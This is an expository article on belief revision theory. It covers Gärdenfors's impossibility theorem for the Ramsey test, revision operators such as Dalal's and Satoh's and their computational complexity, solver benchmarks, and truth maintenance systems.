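Gärdenfors was looking for a logic of conditionals that did not rely on possible worlds, and the Ramsey test seemed to provide one. If a reasoner accepts "if p, then q" exactly when revising its beliefs by p would lead it to accept q, then every postulate for revision becomes a law about conditionals. The success postulate gives "if p, then p". The closure postulate lets a reasoner who accepts "if p, then q" also accept "if p, then r" whenever q implies r.

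His 1978 results seemed to support this, but the conditions he used then did not include vacuity or the full strength of subexpansion. In *Belief Revision*, his 1992 introduction to the field, he recalls asking whether the test could also be combined with vacuity. He frames the question in terms of preservation, an essentially equivalent rule under which new information compatible with existing beliefs removes none of them. In 1986 he proved that the test and preservation are incompatible except in trivial cases.

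### The impossibility theorem

If conditionals are beliefs like any others, the test makes revision monotone, meaning that when a belief set K is contained in a larger one, K′, K\*p is also contained in K′\*p. The proof begins by showing this. If q is in K\*p, then by the test p > q is in K. It is therefore also in K′, so q is in K′\*p.

To see the conflict, suppose that the water has stopped. Everyone at the waterworks knows that exactly one thing caused this, either a blown fuse, a shut valve or a burst pipe. The day controller reads a pressure gauge and learns that the pipe is intact. The night controller reads a sensor and learns that the valve is open. Their supervisor has both readings and concludes that the fuse has blown. All three revise their beliefs by the same method. An electrician now reports that the fuse has not blown.

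1. The report is compatible with everything the day controller believes. By preservation it still believes that the pipe is intact and that there is exactly one cause. By success it accepts the report, so it concludes that the valve is shut.
2. By the same reasoning, the night controller concludes that the pipe has burst.
3. The supervisor began with all the beliefs of the other two. Revision is monotone, so it now believes everything they believe, including both that the pipe is intact and that it has burst.
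4. The supervisor's beliefs were consistent, and so is the report. The consistency postulate therefore requires a consistent result, which contradicts step 3.

According to the theorem, no method of revision can be monotone and also satisfy success, consistency and preservation if some belief set is compatible with each of three mutually exclusive sentences. This condition is very weak, since it requires only that a reasoner can be undecided between three possibilities.

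*Belief revision and rational inference* (Freund and Lehmann, 1994) gives a shorter proof for methods that must also handle the inconsistent belief set. The inconsistent set contains every belief set. Revising a consistent K by a tautology returns K, so by monotony, revising the inconsistent set by a tautology must give a set that contains every consistent K and is therefore inconsistent. Gärdenfors's proof is more telling because it doesn't depend on what a reasoner should do once its beliefs are inconsistent.

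### Which assumption to give up

The supervisor should not believe both conclusions. The report shows that the gauge or the sensor is wrong, so the supervisor should trust whichever it finds more reliable, or suspend judgement. In either case it rejects a conditional that one of its colleagues accepts, although it knows everything that colleague knows. In an everyday case from Lindström, somebody accepts "if there is a storm tomorrow, the old oak tree will still stand", and then learns that the tree has termites. They give up the conditional without giving up any belief about the facts.

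Contraction causes similar trouble. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, giving up a belief usually lends support to new conditionals, but the inclusion postulate forbids contraction from adding beliefs. Suppose a controller treats its light as more reliable than its meter, and accepts "if only one of the two readings is right, it is the light's". If it then doubts the light, it gives up its belief that the pump is on but keeps its belief about the water. It now accepts "if only one of the two readings is right, it is the meter's", which it did not accept before.

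Isaac Levi concluded that conditionals are not beliefs. On his view they are neither true nor false, so they do not belong in a belief set, and the Ramsey test only determines when a reasoner may accept one. The supervisor then has all the day controller's beliefs but need not accept its conditionals, and the proof that revision is monotone fails. Leitgeb's *On the Ramsey Test without Triviality* classifies the possible replies to the theorem and uses ranked models to show that preservation and the Ramsey test can both hold if conditionals do not describe anything.

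Lindström objects that Levi's reply gives no way to evaluate a conditional inside another, such as "if the fuse is sound, then if the valve is open, the pipe has burst". The reply also means that a knowledge base cannot be revised by a conditional, because AGM revises only by sentences that can be beliefs.

In Lindström's own solution, conditionals are true or false, but what they express depends on the beliefs of whoever accepts them. Someone who knows that Bizet was French but not where Verdi came from can truly say "if Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Verdi was French". Someone who knows only that Verdi was Italian would say that if they were compatriots, Bizet was Italian. Similarly, "if the fuse is sound, the valve is shut" expresses one proposition for the day controller and another for the supervisor. The supervisor believes the proposition the sentence expresses for the day controller,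 but doesn't have to accept the sentence itself. Lindström proves that non-trivial systems of this kind satisfy success, consistency, preservation and the Ramsey test together, and they can handle nested conditionals.

Levi and Lindström block the proof at the same step, and the oak tree example suggests that they are right to do so. Learning new facts can make a reasoner give up some conditionals, so a reasoner who gains factual beliefs should not have to keep all the old conditionals.

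Giving up preservation instead would undermine reasoning by elimination, which the day controller used to reach its conclusion. Without preservation, it might respond to the electrician's report by dropping its belief that the pipe is intact. But preservation is inappropriate when the world has changed. If the electrician had replaced a blown fuse, nobody should infer that the valve is shut. Michael Morreau therefore based the Ramsey test on update, which does not satisfy preservation, and that combination is consistent.

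One could also weaken the test. With preservation, the full test has the odd consequence that a controller that believes the pump is on and that today is Tuesday has to accept "if the pump is on, today is Tuesday", since learning something it already believes changes nothing. In 1987 Gärdenfors formulated weaker tests that avoid this result, but found that they still lead to triviality when combined with preservation. A more drastic restriction, applying the test only to reasoners who have an opinion on every question, escapes the theorem because no consistent belief set of this kind is contained in a larger consistent one. However, hardly any real reasoner meets this condition.

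Charles Cross and Richmond Thomason kept the Ramsey test but used a four-valued logic and allowed revision only by atomic sentences and their negations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as of 2025 no AGM-style operation was generally recognized as an adequate treatment of conditionals.

### Reading revision as default inference

Around the same time, AI researchers were studying a related kind of conditional. A program given only the fact that Tweety is a bird should conclude that Tweety flies, but withdraw that conclusion if it is then told that Tweety is a penguin. Deduction cannot do this, so researchers designed nonmonotonic logics, in which adding premises can cancel a conclusion.

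Makinson and Gärdenfors (1991), in *Relations between the logic of theory change and nonmonotonic logic*, showed how to translate between these logics and belief revision. Write p ⇝ q for "from p, normally q". The translation holds K fixed and sets:

p ⇝ q if and only if q ∈ K\*p

The right-hand side is the same as in the Ramsey test, but the impossibility theorem doesn't apply because no belief set contains a sentence with ⇝. The sign describes the reasoner's inferences from outside and is not part of the language of the reasoner's beliefs.

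In this reading, K contains what the reasoner expects when it has no particular information, for instance that an unknown animal is not a penguin. These expectations can be much weaker than ordinary beliefs, and the reasoner gives them up readily. Gärdenfors (1993) argues in *The Role of Expectations in Reasoning* that considering them greatly improves our understanding of how people use logic in practice.

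Freund and Lehmann set out which postulate yields which rule:

| Revision postulate | Rule of default inference | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Reflexivity | p ⇝ p |
| Extensionality | Left logical equivalence | Equivalent premises have the same conclusions |
| Closure | Right weakening | If p ⇝ q and q implies r, then p ⇝ r |
| Closure | And | If p ⇝ q and p ⇝ r, then p ⇝ q∧r |
| Consistency | Consistency preservation | Only a contradiction leads to a contradiction |
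| Superexpansion | Conditionalization | If p∧q ⇝ r, then p ⇝ (q→r) |
| Subexpansion | Rational monotonicity | If p ⇝ r, and not p ⇝ ¬q, then p∧q ⇝ r |

The table omits inclusion and vacuity because they relate the revised beliefs to the original belief set K, and an inference relation has no separate K. If we take K to be the set of sentences that normally follow from a tautology, the last two rules cover both postulates.

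Logicians call a relation that obeys all these rules a consistency-preserving rational consequence relation. Freund and Lehmann also prove that, conversely, every such relation comes from some belief set and some revision operation that satisfies all eight AGM postulates. The inferences of such a default reasoner can therefore be described by a plausibility order on worlds, where p ⇝ q holds when q is true in all the most plausible p-worlds.

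Here is an order for Tweety, about whom the reasoner so far knows nothing:

| Rank | Worlds |
|---|---|
| 0 | Tweety is not a penguin, and flies if it is a bird |
| 1 | Tweety is a bird that does not fly, whether a penguin or not |
| 2 | Tweety is a penguin that flies, or a penguin that is not a bird |

If the reasoner learns that Tweety is a bird, the most plausible worlds have rank 0, and in them Tweety flies. If it learns that Tweety is a penguin, the most plausible world has rank 1, and there Tweety is a bird that does not fly. Learning that Tweety is both a bird and a penguin leads to the same world, so with the added premise that Tweety is a penguin, the reasoner no longer concludes that Tweety flies.

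Rational monotonicity prevents the reasoner from withdrawing conclusions without cause. It allows the change in the penguin case because the reasoner expected a bird not to be a penguin. But if the reasoner learns that Tweety is green, and had no expectation about a bird's colour, it must still conclude that Tweety flies.

### What the translation leaves out

A revision operation takes two arguments, the old belief set and the new information, whereas default inference takes only a premise. Freund and Lehmann found that the two match exactly if AGM gains a postulate saying that revising any two belief sets by information that contradicts both gives the same result. Suppose one controller believes that the pump is on and water is flowing, and another believes that the pump is on and no water is flowing. When both learn that the pump is off, they must end up with the same beliefs, so at least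 one of them loses its belief about the water. Freund and Lehmann defend the postulate as the right addition to AGM, while conceding that it conflicts to some degree with keeping as many old beliefs as possible. It causes no problem for a default reasoner with one fixed stock of expectations, but it seems wrong for the two controllers, since each may have a reliable flow meter.

The translation also assumes that the ranking already exists. If we swap the penguin that flies with the penguin that does not in the ranking, the new ranking still satisfies every rule in the table, but a reasoner using it concludes that penguins fly. TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) makes a similar point with a Tweety example in which AGM permits all three ways to retract beliefs. A default logic, by contrast, computes its conclusions from stated rules, such as "birds normally fly" and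 "penguins normally do not".

David Poole's 1988 method treats defaults as a list of sentences. It finds every maximal subset of the list that is consistent with the facts, and a cautious reasoner accepts only what follows from each of these subsets together with the facts. Makinson and Gärdenfors found this nearly identical to full meet revision. When new information contradicts a belief set, full meet revision keeps only the consequences of the new information. Poole's method avoids this loss because it works on a written list instead of a belief set. But if the facts are that Tweety is a bird and a penguin, the reasoner can keep either "if it is a bird, it flies" or "if it is a penguin, it does not fly", but not both, and so reaches no conclusion about flying. To conclude that Tweety does not fly, the reasoner needs an added rule that more specific defaults take priority.

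Another method makes every world as plausible as the rules allow. Given that birds normally fly, that penguins are normally birds and that penguins normally do not fly, it produces the order above without an explicit instruction to prefer more specific rules. But it is too cautious in other cases. If we add the rule "birds normally have wings", the reasoner concludes that a bird has wings but draws no conclusion about a penguin's wings. A world with a flightless penguin already breaks the rule about flying, and breaking a second rule about birds does not make it less plausible. All eight postulates are satisfied whether a wingless penguin is less plausible than a winged one or equally plausible.

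## Revising a finite knowledge base by computer

A program cannot store an infinite belief set, and it can store a ranking of worlds only for a small language. To revise a knowledge base, it needs a finite text to represent the belief set and a rule to compute the ranking from that text.

### AGM for a single formula

Katsuno and Mendelzon replaced the belief set by writing the whole knowledge base as one formula, ψ. This loses nothing when the language has finitely many atoms, because a formula can describe any set of worlds by spelling out each world and joining the descriptions with "or". Write ψ∘p for the knowledge base after revision by p. Konieczny, Lagniez and Marquis, in *Boosting Distance-Based Revision using SAT Encodings*, list the six conditions:

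- R1: ψ∘p implies p.
- R2: if ψ∧p is consistent, then ψ∘p is equivalent to ψ∧p.
- R3: if p is consistent, so is ψ∘p.
- R4: equivalent knowledge bases revised by equivalent news give equivalent results.
- R5: (ψ∘p)∧q implies ψ∘(p∧q).
- R6: if (ψ∘p)∧q is consistent, then ψ∘(p∧q) implies (ψ∘p)∧q.

R1 is the success postulate, R2 combines inclusion with vacuity, and R3 is consistency. R4 extends extensionality so that the result does not depend on how the knowledge base is worded. R5 and R6 are superexpansion and subexpansion. Closure needs no counterpart, because a formula already determines its consequences.

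Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that a revision operator ∘ meets all six conditions exactly when each knowledge base ψ can be given a plausibility order on worlds such that ψ∘p always allows exactly the most plausible worlds where p is true. In each order, the worlds where ψ is true must be tied for first place, and equivalent knowledge bases must have the same order.

This is Grove's result for a finite language, except that it covers all knowledge bases at once. The conditions do not connect the orders of knowledge bases that differ in content, so an operator could keep the controller's belief about the water when ψ is "the pump is on and water is flowing", but forget everything when ψ also includes a claim about the inspector.

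A simple way to get all the orders from one rule is to rank each world by its distance from the nearest world of ψ. The worlds of ψ then have rank 0, every other world has a higher rank, and all six conditions hold. According to *Characterization of Logic Program Revision as an Extension of Propositional Revision* (2015), the literature contained no interesting operators that met all six conditions other than those based on distance. The crudest distance is 0 between a world and itself and 1 between any two different worlds, which gives full meet revision.

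### Counting the atoms that change

Dalal (1988), in *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision*, measured distance by counting the atoms on which two worlds differ. His operator works in three steps:

1. Compare every world of ψ with every world of p, and count the atoms on which they differ.
2. Find the smallest count, k.
3. Keep the worlds of p that differ from some world of ψ on exactly k atoms.

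Suppose the waterworks has three sensors, and the controller believes that all of them work. Let the atoms a, b and c stand for "sensor 1 works", "sensor 2 works" and "sensor 3 works". A test then shows that either only sensor 1 has failed or only sensors 2 and 3 have. The first possibility changes the truth value of one atom and the second changes two, so the smallest distance is 1 and the controller concludes that only sensor 1 has failed.

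Dalal also showed how to get this result without listing worlds. The program relaxes ψ until it is consistent with the news. To relax ψ with respect to one atom, the program makes a copy of ψ with that atom set to true and another with it set to false, and joins the copies with "or". For a∧b∧c and the atom a, this gives b∧c. The program does the same for each atom and joins the results with "or":

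(b∧c) ∨ (a∧c) ∨ (a∧b)

The relaxed formula means that at least two sensors work. It is consistent with the news, and together they imply that only sensor 1 has failed. If the news had been that at least two sensors had failed, the program would have had to relax the formula again, to "at least one sensor works".

Every round requires a consistency check, and the formula can grow quickly. With n atoms, one relaxation can produce 2n copies of the formula, so three rounds with 20 atoms could produce 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 copies of ψ before simplification. Dalal reduced the work by showing that the program only has to relax the atoms that are in conflict. *Belief Revision in Sentential Decision Diagrams* (2022) applies the same relaxation to knowledge bases stored as circuits designed for fast logical operations.

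### What the count leaves out

Dalal's operator ranks the pump controller's possible worlds without using any information about meters or pipes. The world pq has rank 0, ¬pq and p¬q both have rank 1, and ¬p¬q has rank 2. If the controller learns that the pump is off, it still believes that water is flowing. If it learns that no water is flowing, it still believes that the pump is on, although the engineer who knows the pipe considers a running pump with no flow the least plausible combination.

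Writing the rule "if the pump is on, water is flowing" into the knowledge base does not help, because p∧q already implies it and, by R4, the result of a revision does not depend on how the knowledge base is worded. To protect the rule, the engineer has to add it to the new information. If the controller revises by "no water is flowing, and if the pump is on, water is flowing", the revised knowledge base implies that the pump is off. Dalal suggested protecting formulas in this way when using the operator for diagnosis.

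The result also depends on which sentences the designer chooses as atoms. Suppose the controller's atoms are "the pump is on" and "the water agrees with the pump", meaning that water flows exactly when the pump is on. Both are true at first. When the controller learns that the pump is off, the smallest change is to keep the second atom, so it now concludes that the water has stopped. Both choices of atoms describe the same four worlds, but the operator ranks those worlds differently. Dalal asked that the result not depend on the names of the atoms, and his operator ensures this, but the condition covers only renaming atoms, not choosing different ones.

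Counting treats all atoms as equally likely to change. If each sensor fails independently with a probability of 1%, a failure of sensor 1 alone is 99 times as likely as a failure of sensors 2 and 3 alone, and Dalal's conclusion is sensible. But if sensors 2 and 3 share an unreliable power supply, their joint failure may be more likely. Adding an atom for the power supply makes the problem worse, because a failed supply would then change three atoms instead of two.

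Weights can correct this. If a change to sensor 1 has weight 3 and a change to either of the others has weight 1, the distances are 3 and 2, and the revised knowledge base implies that sensors 2 and 3 have failed. Konieczny and colleagues also let the designer group atoms into topics, measure the distance within each topic, and combine the results. All these operators still satisfy R1 to R6. The designer has to supply the weights, but assigning one to each atom is far less work than assigning a rank to each world.

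### Satoh, Borgida and Weber

Three other operators compare the sets of atoms on which worlds differ, instead of counting the atoms, and rank one set ahead of another only if the first is a proper subset of the second. In the sensor example the two sets are {a} and {b, c}. Neither contains the other, so Satoh's operator leaves both diagnoses open.

The definitions, which Nebel (1996), in *How Hard is it to Revise a Belief Base?*, sets out side by side, differ in how they use these sets:

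- Satoh's operator compares all worlds of ψ with all worlds of the news, finds the smallest difference sets overall, and keeps the worlds of the news that produce one of them.
- Borgida's operator takes each world of ψ separately and keeps the worlds of the news closest to it. It does this only if the news contradicts ψ, and otherwise just adds the news.
- Weber's operator collects every atom that appears in any of Satoh's smallest sets. It then keeps each world of the news that matches some world of ψ on all the other atoms.

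Three cases separate the operators:

| | Believes that all three sensors work; learns that only 1 failed, or only 2 and 3 | Believes that all three work; learns that 1 and 2 do not both work | Believes that 1 and 2 work, has no view on 3; learns that only 1 failed, or all three | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalal | Only 1 failed | Exactly one of 1 and 2 failed | Only 1 failed | R1–R6 |
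| Satoh | Both possibilities open | Exactly one of 1 and 2 failed | Only 1 failed | R1–R5 |
| Borgida | Both possibilities open | Exactly one of 1 and 2 failed | Both possibilities open | R1–R5 |
| Weber | Both possibilities open | One or both of 1 and 2 failed | Only 1 failed | R1–R4 |

In the middle case, all four operators keep the belief that sensor 3 works. In the last case, Borgida's operator also considers the world in which sensor 3 had already failed. Moving from that world to "only sensor 1 failed" changes atoms a and c, while moving to "all three failed" changes a and b, so neither is closer.

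The same example shows why Satoh's, Borgida's and Weber's operators all violate R6. Suppose the controller believes that all three sensors work and then learns that one of three failures has occurred: sensor 1 alone, sensor 2 alone, or sensors 2 and 3 together. All three operators rule out the joint failure, because a failure of sensor 2 alone changes less. If the controller then adds the information that sensor 2 has not failed alone, it concludes that sensor 1 has failed. If it had received both pieces of information at once, it would also have considered it possible that sensors 2 and 3 had failed together. R6 does not allow this difference, but the behaviour is defensible for the same reason as with interval orders.

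Weber's violation of R5 is harder to defend. When the controller learns that sensors 1 and 2 do not both work, Weber's operator leaves open that both have failed. If the controller then adds that sensor 1 has failed, it cannot tell whether sensor 2 works. If it instead learns both facts together, it concludes that sensor 2 works. The operator allows a double failure only because it pools the atoms of two separate explanations.

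### The cost of answering a question

A user of a knowledge base wants to know whether some sentence q follows from ψ∘p. Even without revision, this is hard in general. Checking whether a formula is consistent is the SAT problem, which is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the formula's length, although SAT solvers handle many very large formulas. One formula implies another exactly when the first is inconsistent with the negation of the second, so checking implication is coNP-complete. Complexity theorists classify harder problems by how a program could solve them if it could call a SAT solver.

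Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob classified the main operators in 1992. Nebel gives the results for full meet revision, and Creignou, Pichler and Woltran (2017), in *Do Hard SAT-Related Reasoning Tasks Become Easier in the Krom Fragment?*, those for Dalal and Satoh. Every entry here concerns whether q follows from ψ∘p:

| Operator | Any formulas | Horn formulas | Work required in the general case |
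|---|---|---|---|
| Full meet | coNP(3)-complete | Polynomial | Two calls to a SAT solver |
| Dalal | Θ₂P-complete | Θ₂P-complete | A number of calls that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size |
| Satoh | Π₂P-complete | coNP-complete | A search in which checking each candidate needs a SAT call of its own |

Eiter and Gottlob also placed Borgida's and Weber's operators in Π₂P. *Database Repairs and Analytic Tableaux* gives the same class for Winslett's operator, which handles changes in the world.

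For full meet revision, the first solver call checks whether ψ contradicts p. If it does, the second call checks whether p alone implies q. Otherwise, the second call checks whether ψ and p together imply q. For Dalal's operator, the program first finds k, the smallest number of atoms on which a world of ψ and a world of p differ. With 1,000 atoms, it can check whether some pair differs on at most 500 atoms, then on at most 250 or 750, halving the range each time. Ten such calls find k, and one more looks for a world of p where q is false, at distance k from some world of ψ. Satoh's operator has no single number to search for. A program that finds a candidate world where q is false still has to show that no other pair of worlds has a difference set strictly contained in that of the pair that produced it, which is a coNP problem.

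Surprisingly, Satoh's operator is computationally harder than Dalal's in general but easier on Horn formulas. A Horn formula is a conjunction of clauses, each with at most one unnegated atom. Simple rules such as "if the pump is on and the valve is open, water flows" have this form, and checking a Horn formula for consistency takes only polynomial time.

Dalal's operator stays hard to compute because it requires finding the smallest number of changes. Suppose the knowledge base lists pairs of pumps that never run together, and new information says that all the pumps are running. The distance is the smallest number of pumps that must be switched off so that no forbidden pair is running. Finding that number is a well-known NP-hard problem, even though every sentence in the knowledge base is a short Horn clause. Creignou and colleagues build on this connection to show that Dalal's operator remains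 Θ₂P-complete even if the formulas are Horn and no clause has more than two literals. Satoh's operator only needs a set of pumps to switch off from which none can be left out, and a program can check any proposed set quickly.

Short messages help more than simple formulas do. A closest world can differ only in atoms that the message mentions, since changing any other atom would add to the difference without helping to satisfy the message. If a message mentions three sensors, the program can use the SAT solver to check which of the eight combinations of their values ψ allows, then work out the closest changes under any of the four operators. The number of calls depends on the message, not on the size of the knowledge base. If ψ is also a Horn formula, each call is fast. Nebel notes that in databases the new information is usually short compared with the stored knowledge. He also shows that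 short messages do not similarly reduce the work for the usual methods that revise separate stored sentences.

### One class for the whole field?

Surveys sometimes give a single figure for all of this. Almeida and Casals write that AGM revision is "generally co-NP-complete" and refer to Nebel. Nebel's own results rule that out for the general case, unless NP and coNP are the same class, which few researchers expect. His argument needs only R2, R3 and two questions:

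1. Revise ψ by a tautology and ask whether the result implies ψ. If ψ is consistent, R2 says that nothing changes, so the answer is yes. If ψ is inconsistent, R3 makes the result consistent, so the answer is no. Revision therefore solves SAT.
2. Take a new atom x, revise "if ψ, then x" by a tautology, and ask whether the result implies x. The answer is yes exactly when ψ is a tautology. Revision therefore also solves the mirror-image problem.

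Any operator that satisfies R2 and R3 is thus at least as hard as both problems, even when the new information is as short as possible. The coNP figure holds in particular cases, such as Satoh's operator on Horn formulas.

Checking whether ψ∘p allows a given world is still in Θ₂P for Dalal's operator, but for Satoh's it is in Σ₂P, the class of problems whose complements are in Π₂P. Eiter and Gottlob (1993), in *The Complexity of Nested Counterfactuals and Iterated Knowledge Base Revisions*, studied chains such as "if the fuse were sound, then if the valve were open, the pipe would have burst", which correspond to a sequence of revisions. Evaluating a chain is Π₂P-complete however many links it has. If the chain may also contain negated conditionals, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

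### The size of the revised knowledge base

A program that has to answer many questions would do better to compute ψ∘p once, store it and query it like any other formula. This works only if the stored formula is reasonably short, and Dalal's relaxation can make it enormous.

*Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms* (Cadoli, Donini and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes between representing a set of worlds and representing a set of theorems. A program needs only the theorems to answer questions, so its stored formula can use extra atoms that never appear in a question. The formula is called query-equivalent to the revised knowledge base if it gives the right answers to all questions about the original atoms.

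For Dalal's operator, Konieczny and colleagues build a short formula of this kind:

1. They rename every atom in ψ, so that the renamed copy cannot contradict the news p, and join the copy to p.
2. For each atom they add a marker, which must be true whenever the atom and its renamed version have different truth values.
3. A MaxSAT solver, which looks for the assignment that breaks as few optional constraints as possible, finds the smallest number of true markers. This is the distance k.
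4. They add a clause set that fixes the number at k.

The length of the result is polynomial in the lengths of ψ and p. Any later question then needs only an ordinary implication check, which is coNP-complete, so the program does the harder part of the computation only once.

Weber's operator allows an even simpler method. Once the program knows which atoms appear in the smallest difference sets, it renames those atoms in ψ and conjoins the result with p. The new formula is about as long as ψ and p together. A comparable method is unlikely to exist for Satoh's operator, although answering a question is Π₂P-complete for both. Cadoli, Donini and colleagues (1995), in *Size of a revised knowledge base*, point out that operators with the same time complexity can differ in whether the revised knowledge base has a compact form. Nebel explains that if revised knowledge bases always had compact forms,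 the classes above NP would stop getting harder after a certain level, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. For Horn knowledge bases, Liberatore, in *Compilability and compact representations of revision of Horn knowledge bases*, gives a compact formula for every operator that has one.

A program can also keep the result short by choosing one smallest set of changes and applying it to ψ, as in the choice revision of *A Consistency-Based Model for Belief Change*. The result is never longer than ψ and p together. In the sensor example, the program might pick {b, c}, replace b and c by their negations, and store a∧¬b∧¬c. But the controller would then believe that sensors 2 and 3 have failed, though the evidence against sensor 1 was just as strong. Dalal's principles rule out such arbitrary choices, whereas Doyle would accept them.

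A reasoner whose ranking does not come from a distance has to store the ranking as well. *Representing states in iterated belief revision* (2023) compares four ways of doing this. An explicit comparison of worlds always grows exponentially with the number of atoms. The most compact of the four is a list of formulas in which each formula takes priority over all the earlier ones. A program can convert the other three into such a list with only a polynomial increase in length, but the reverse conversion can increase the length exponentially.

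### Solvers and their measured times

Delgrande, Liu and colleagues built COBA 2.0, an early system for revision and contraction that uses a SAT solver to check consistency. Konieczny and colleagues examined three earlier implementations, including COBA 2.0, and found either no measurements or tests with at most a few dozen atoms.

They tested their own encoding on much larger problems. Since they could not find any test problems from a real application, they took 220 inconsistent formulas from a 2011 solver competition, with an average of 83,240 atoms and 279,887 clauses. From each they drew a random consistent 80% of the clauses as the knowledge base, and a smaller random selection as contradictory news. Each problem had a limit of 900 seconds and 8 GiB of memory. For Dalal's operator the results were:

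| News, as a share of the original clauses | Problems solved (of 220) | Average time for solved problems |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 214 | 43.5 s |
| 15% | 202 | 57.6 s |
| 35% | 175 | 60.3 s |
| 50% | 165 | 59.1 s |

The times cover building the formula that represents the revised knowledge base, but not answering queries about it. Dividing the atoms into 20 weighted topics made the problems harder. When the topic distances were added up, the solver finished 156 problems instead of 214 at the smallest news size.

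Hunter and Agapeyev (2020), in *GenC*, took the more direct route of listing every world the news allows and comparing each one with the worlds of the knowledge base. Their solver handles Dalal's operator and variants in which the user ranks atoms by priority. All their test problems had 100 atoms. When the news allowed 16 worlds, the solver took 0.2 seconds for 100,000 clauses and 8.6 seconds for 5 million. When the news allowed 416,492 worlds, the same two sizes took 31 seconds and 4,430 seconds (about 74 minutes). The running time therefore depends heavily on how many worlds the news allows, which is hard to tell from the formula in advance.

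Hunter and Agapeyev describe their solver, *GenC*, as far faster than any existing system, but they don't compare it with the encoding by Konieczny and colleagues, which had already handled formulas hundreds of times as large. However, *GenC* prints the revised beliefs as a simplified formula that a person can read, whereas the encoding is useful only to another solver. Hunter and Agapeyev also report that a program for steering simulated robots through announcements could handle two or three robots with its original revision method and over 100 with the new solver.

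The software index Ecosyste.ms lists bcCompiler, which supports both Dalal's distance, based on counting, and Satoh's minimal sets, based on inclusion, and can use three different kinds of solver. Such tools are still scarce. Hunter and Iglesias (2024) presented another in *Automated Logical Reasoning about Trust and Belief* and remarked that little work goes into practical tools.

Recent research still uses Dalal's 1988 operator. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* treats machine learning as a form of belief change and uses the operator when full meet revision is too coarse. Liberatore (2025) complains in *Iterated belief revision* that the field is "opulent in new proposals and indigent in analyses of existing approaches".

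Almeida and Casals (2026) conclude from the complexity results that exact revision is infeasible for large applications, and that designers will often need approximations that may break the postulates. They recommend going back to the programs of the 1970s and 1980s, whose designers had to think about speed and processing information piece by piece. The measurements suggest that their conclusion is too pessimistic for Dalal's operator, at least when the new information is short. Complexity classes describe the worst case, and the solver solved 97% of the problems in the 5% group exactly. But the competition formulas were cut up at random, and may be easier or harder than the knowledge bases people maintain.

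## Changing the stored sentences, not all their consequences

Condition R4 requires two knowledge bases with the same consequences to change in the same way, however they are worded. Many AI researchers have rejected that condition because the choice of stored sentences can show where a belief came from. Suppose three controllers all believe that the pump is on and that water is flowing, but each stores different sentences. All three learn that the pump is off, delete "the pump is on" and keep their other stored sentences.

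| Stored sentences | Grounds for believing that water flows | Stored after learning ¬p | View on the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| {p, q} | A flow meter | {¬p, q} | Flowing |
| {p, p→q} | The pump moves water whenever it runs | {¬p, p→q} | None |
| {p, p↔q} | The pump moves water whenever it runs, and nothing else does | {¬p, p↔q} | Not flowing |

All three bases have the same eight consequences, yet they lead to the three different outcomes that logic left open when the message first arrived. The stored sentences determine which outcome results, whereas AGM can reproduce the difference only by giving the same belief set three different rankings of worlds.

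### Recording the reasons

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 went further and stored the reasons for statements. It worked alongside a problem-solving program, which made the inferences and reported each one to the system. It stored every statement as a node and every inference as a justification, and worked out which statements the program currently had reason to believe.

A justification consists of a conclusion and two lists of nodes, an in-list and an out-list. It is valid when every node on its in-list is "in" (believed) and every node on its out-list is "out" (not believed). A node is in when it has at least one valid justification that does not depend on the node itself. Premises have a justification with two empty lists, which is always valid. A node that is out need not be false. "Water is flowing" and "water is not flowing" can both be out, which leaves the question open.

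In the pump example, the program might start with these nodes:

1. "The indicator light is lit" is a premise.
2. "The pump is on" has "the indicator light is lit" on its in-list and "the light is faulty" on its out-list.
3. "Water is flowing" has "the pump is on" on its in-list.

Nothing supports "the light is faulty", so it is out and the other three nodes are in. The message "the pump is off" arrives as a new premise. The system does not process the meaning of the sentences it stores, so the problem solver has to report that "on" and "off" contradict each other. The system follows the justifications back from the contradiction, looking for assumptions, which are beliefs that depend on something being out. It finds only "the pump is on". To withdraw it, the system brings "the light is faulty" in, with the contradiction as its justification. "The pump is on" then goes out, and "water is flowing"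 goes out with it, so the controller has no belief either way about whether water is flowing.

Suppose the controller also has a meter, so that "the meter shows a flow" is a second premise and gives "water is flowing" a second justification. When the same message arrives, the system again withdraws "the pump is on" and provisionally marks "water is flowing" as out. It then checks the remaining justifications for "water is flowing", finds that the one from the meter is still valid, and marks the belief as in again.

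The provisional marking prevents beliefs from supporting each other in a circle. Without a meter, a program might infer that water is flowing because the pump is on, and also that the pump is on because water is flowing. If somebody reports that the light is faulty, each of these beliefs still has the other as its justification. A system that only checked for surviving justifications would keep both. Doyle's system first marks both as out and then readmits a belief only if it has support from elsewhere.

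In 1986 Johan de Kleer designed a variant that avoids most of this relabelling. His system stores with each belief the smallest sets of assumptions from which the program has derived it. If a light and a meter both indicate that water is flowing, that belief has two such sets, one containing "the light works" and the other "the meter works". The belief stands as long as the program accepts every assumption in at least one of its sets. The program can therefore explore several incompatible hypotheses at once, which is useful for diagnosing faults.

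Neither system has postulates. If a contradiction depends on several assumptions, Doyle's procedure withdraws one of them, but it has no general standard for choosing which one.

### Databases with priorities

In 1983, Ronald Fagin, Jeffrey Ullman and Moshe Vardi looked at databases that store rules as well as facts. A user of such a database may want to delete a fact that nobody entered but that follows from other entries. Fagin and his colleagues kept the stored sentences separate from their consequences, changed the stored sentences as little as possible, and gave some of them priority.

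Suppose the waterworks database contains the rule "every pump has exactly one operator" and the fact "Ann operates pump 4". A clerk enters "Ben operates pump 4". If the two old sentences have equal priority, the program could drop the fact about Ann, or drop the rule and let the pump have two operators. Database designers treat such a rule as an integrity rule, a condition that every state of the database should meet. If integrity rules take priority, the program drops the fact about Ann.

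Nebel's *Syntax-Based Approaches to Belief Revision* (1992) extends this idea to any number of priority levels. The program starts with the highest level and keeps as many sentences as it can without contradicting the new information. It then adds as many as it can from the next level, and so on down. If it can do this in several ways, it accepts only the conclusions that each resulting set implies when combined with the new information.

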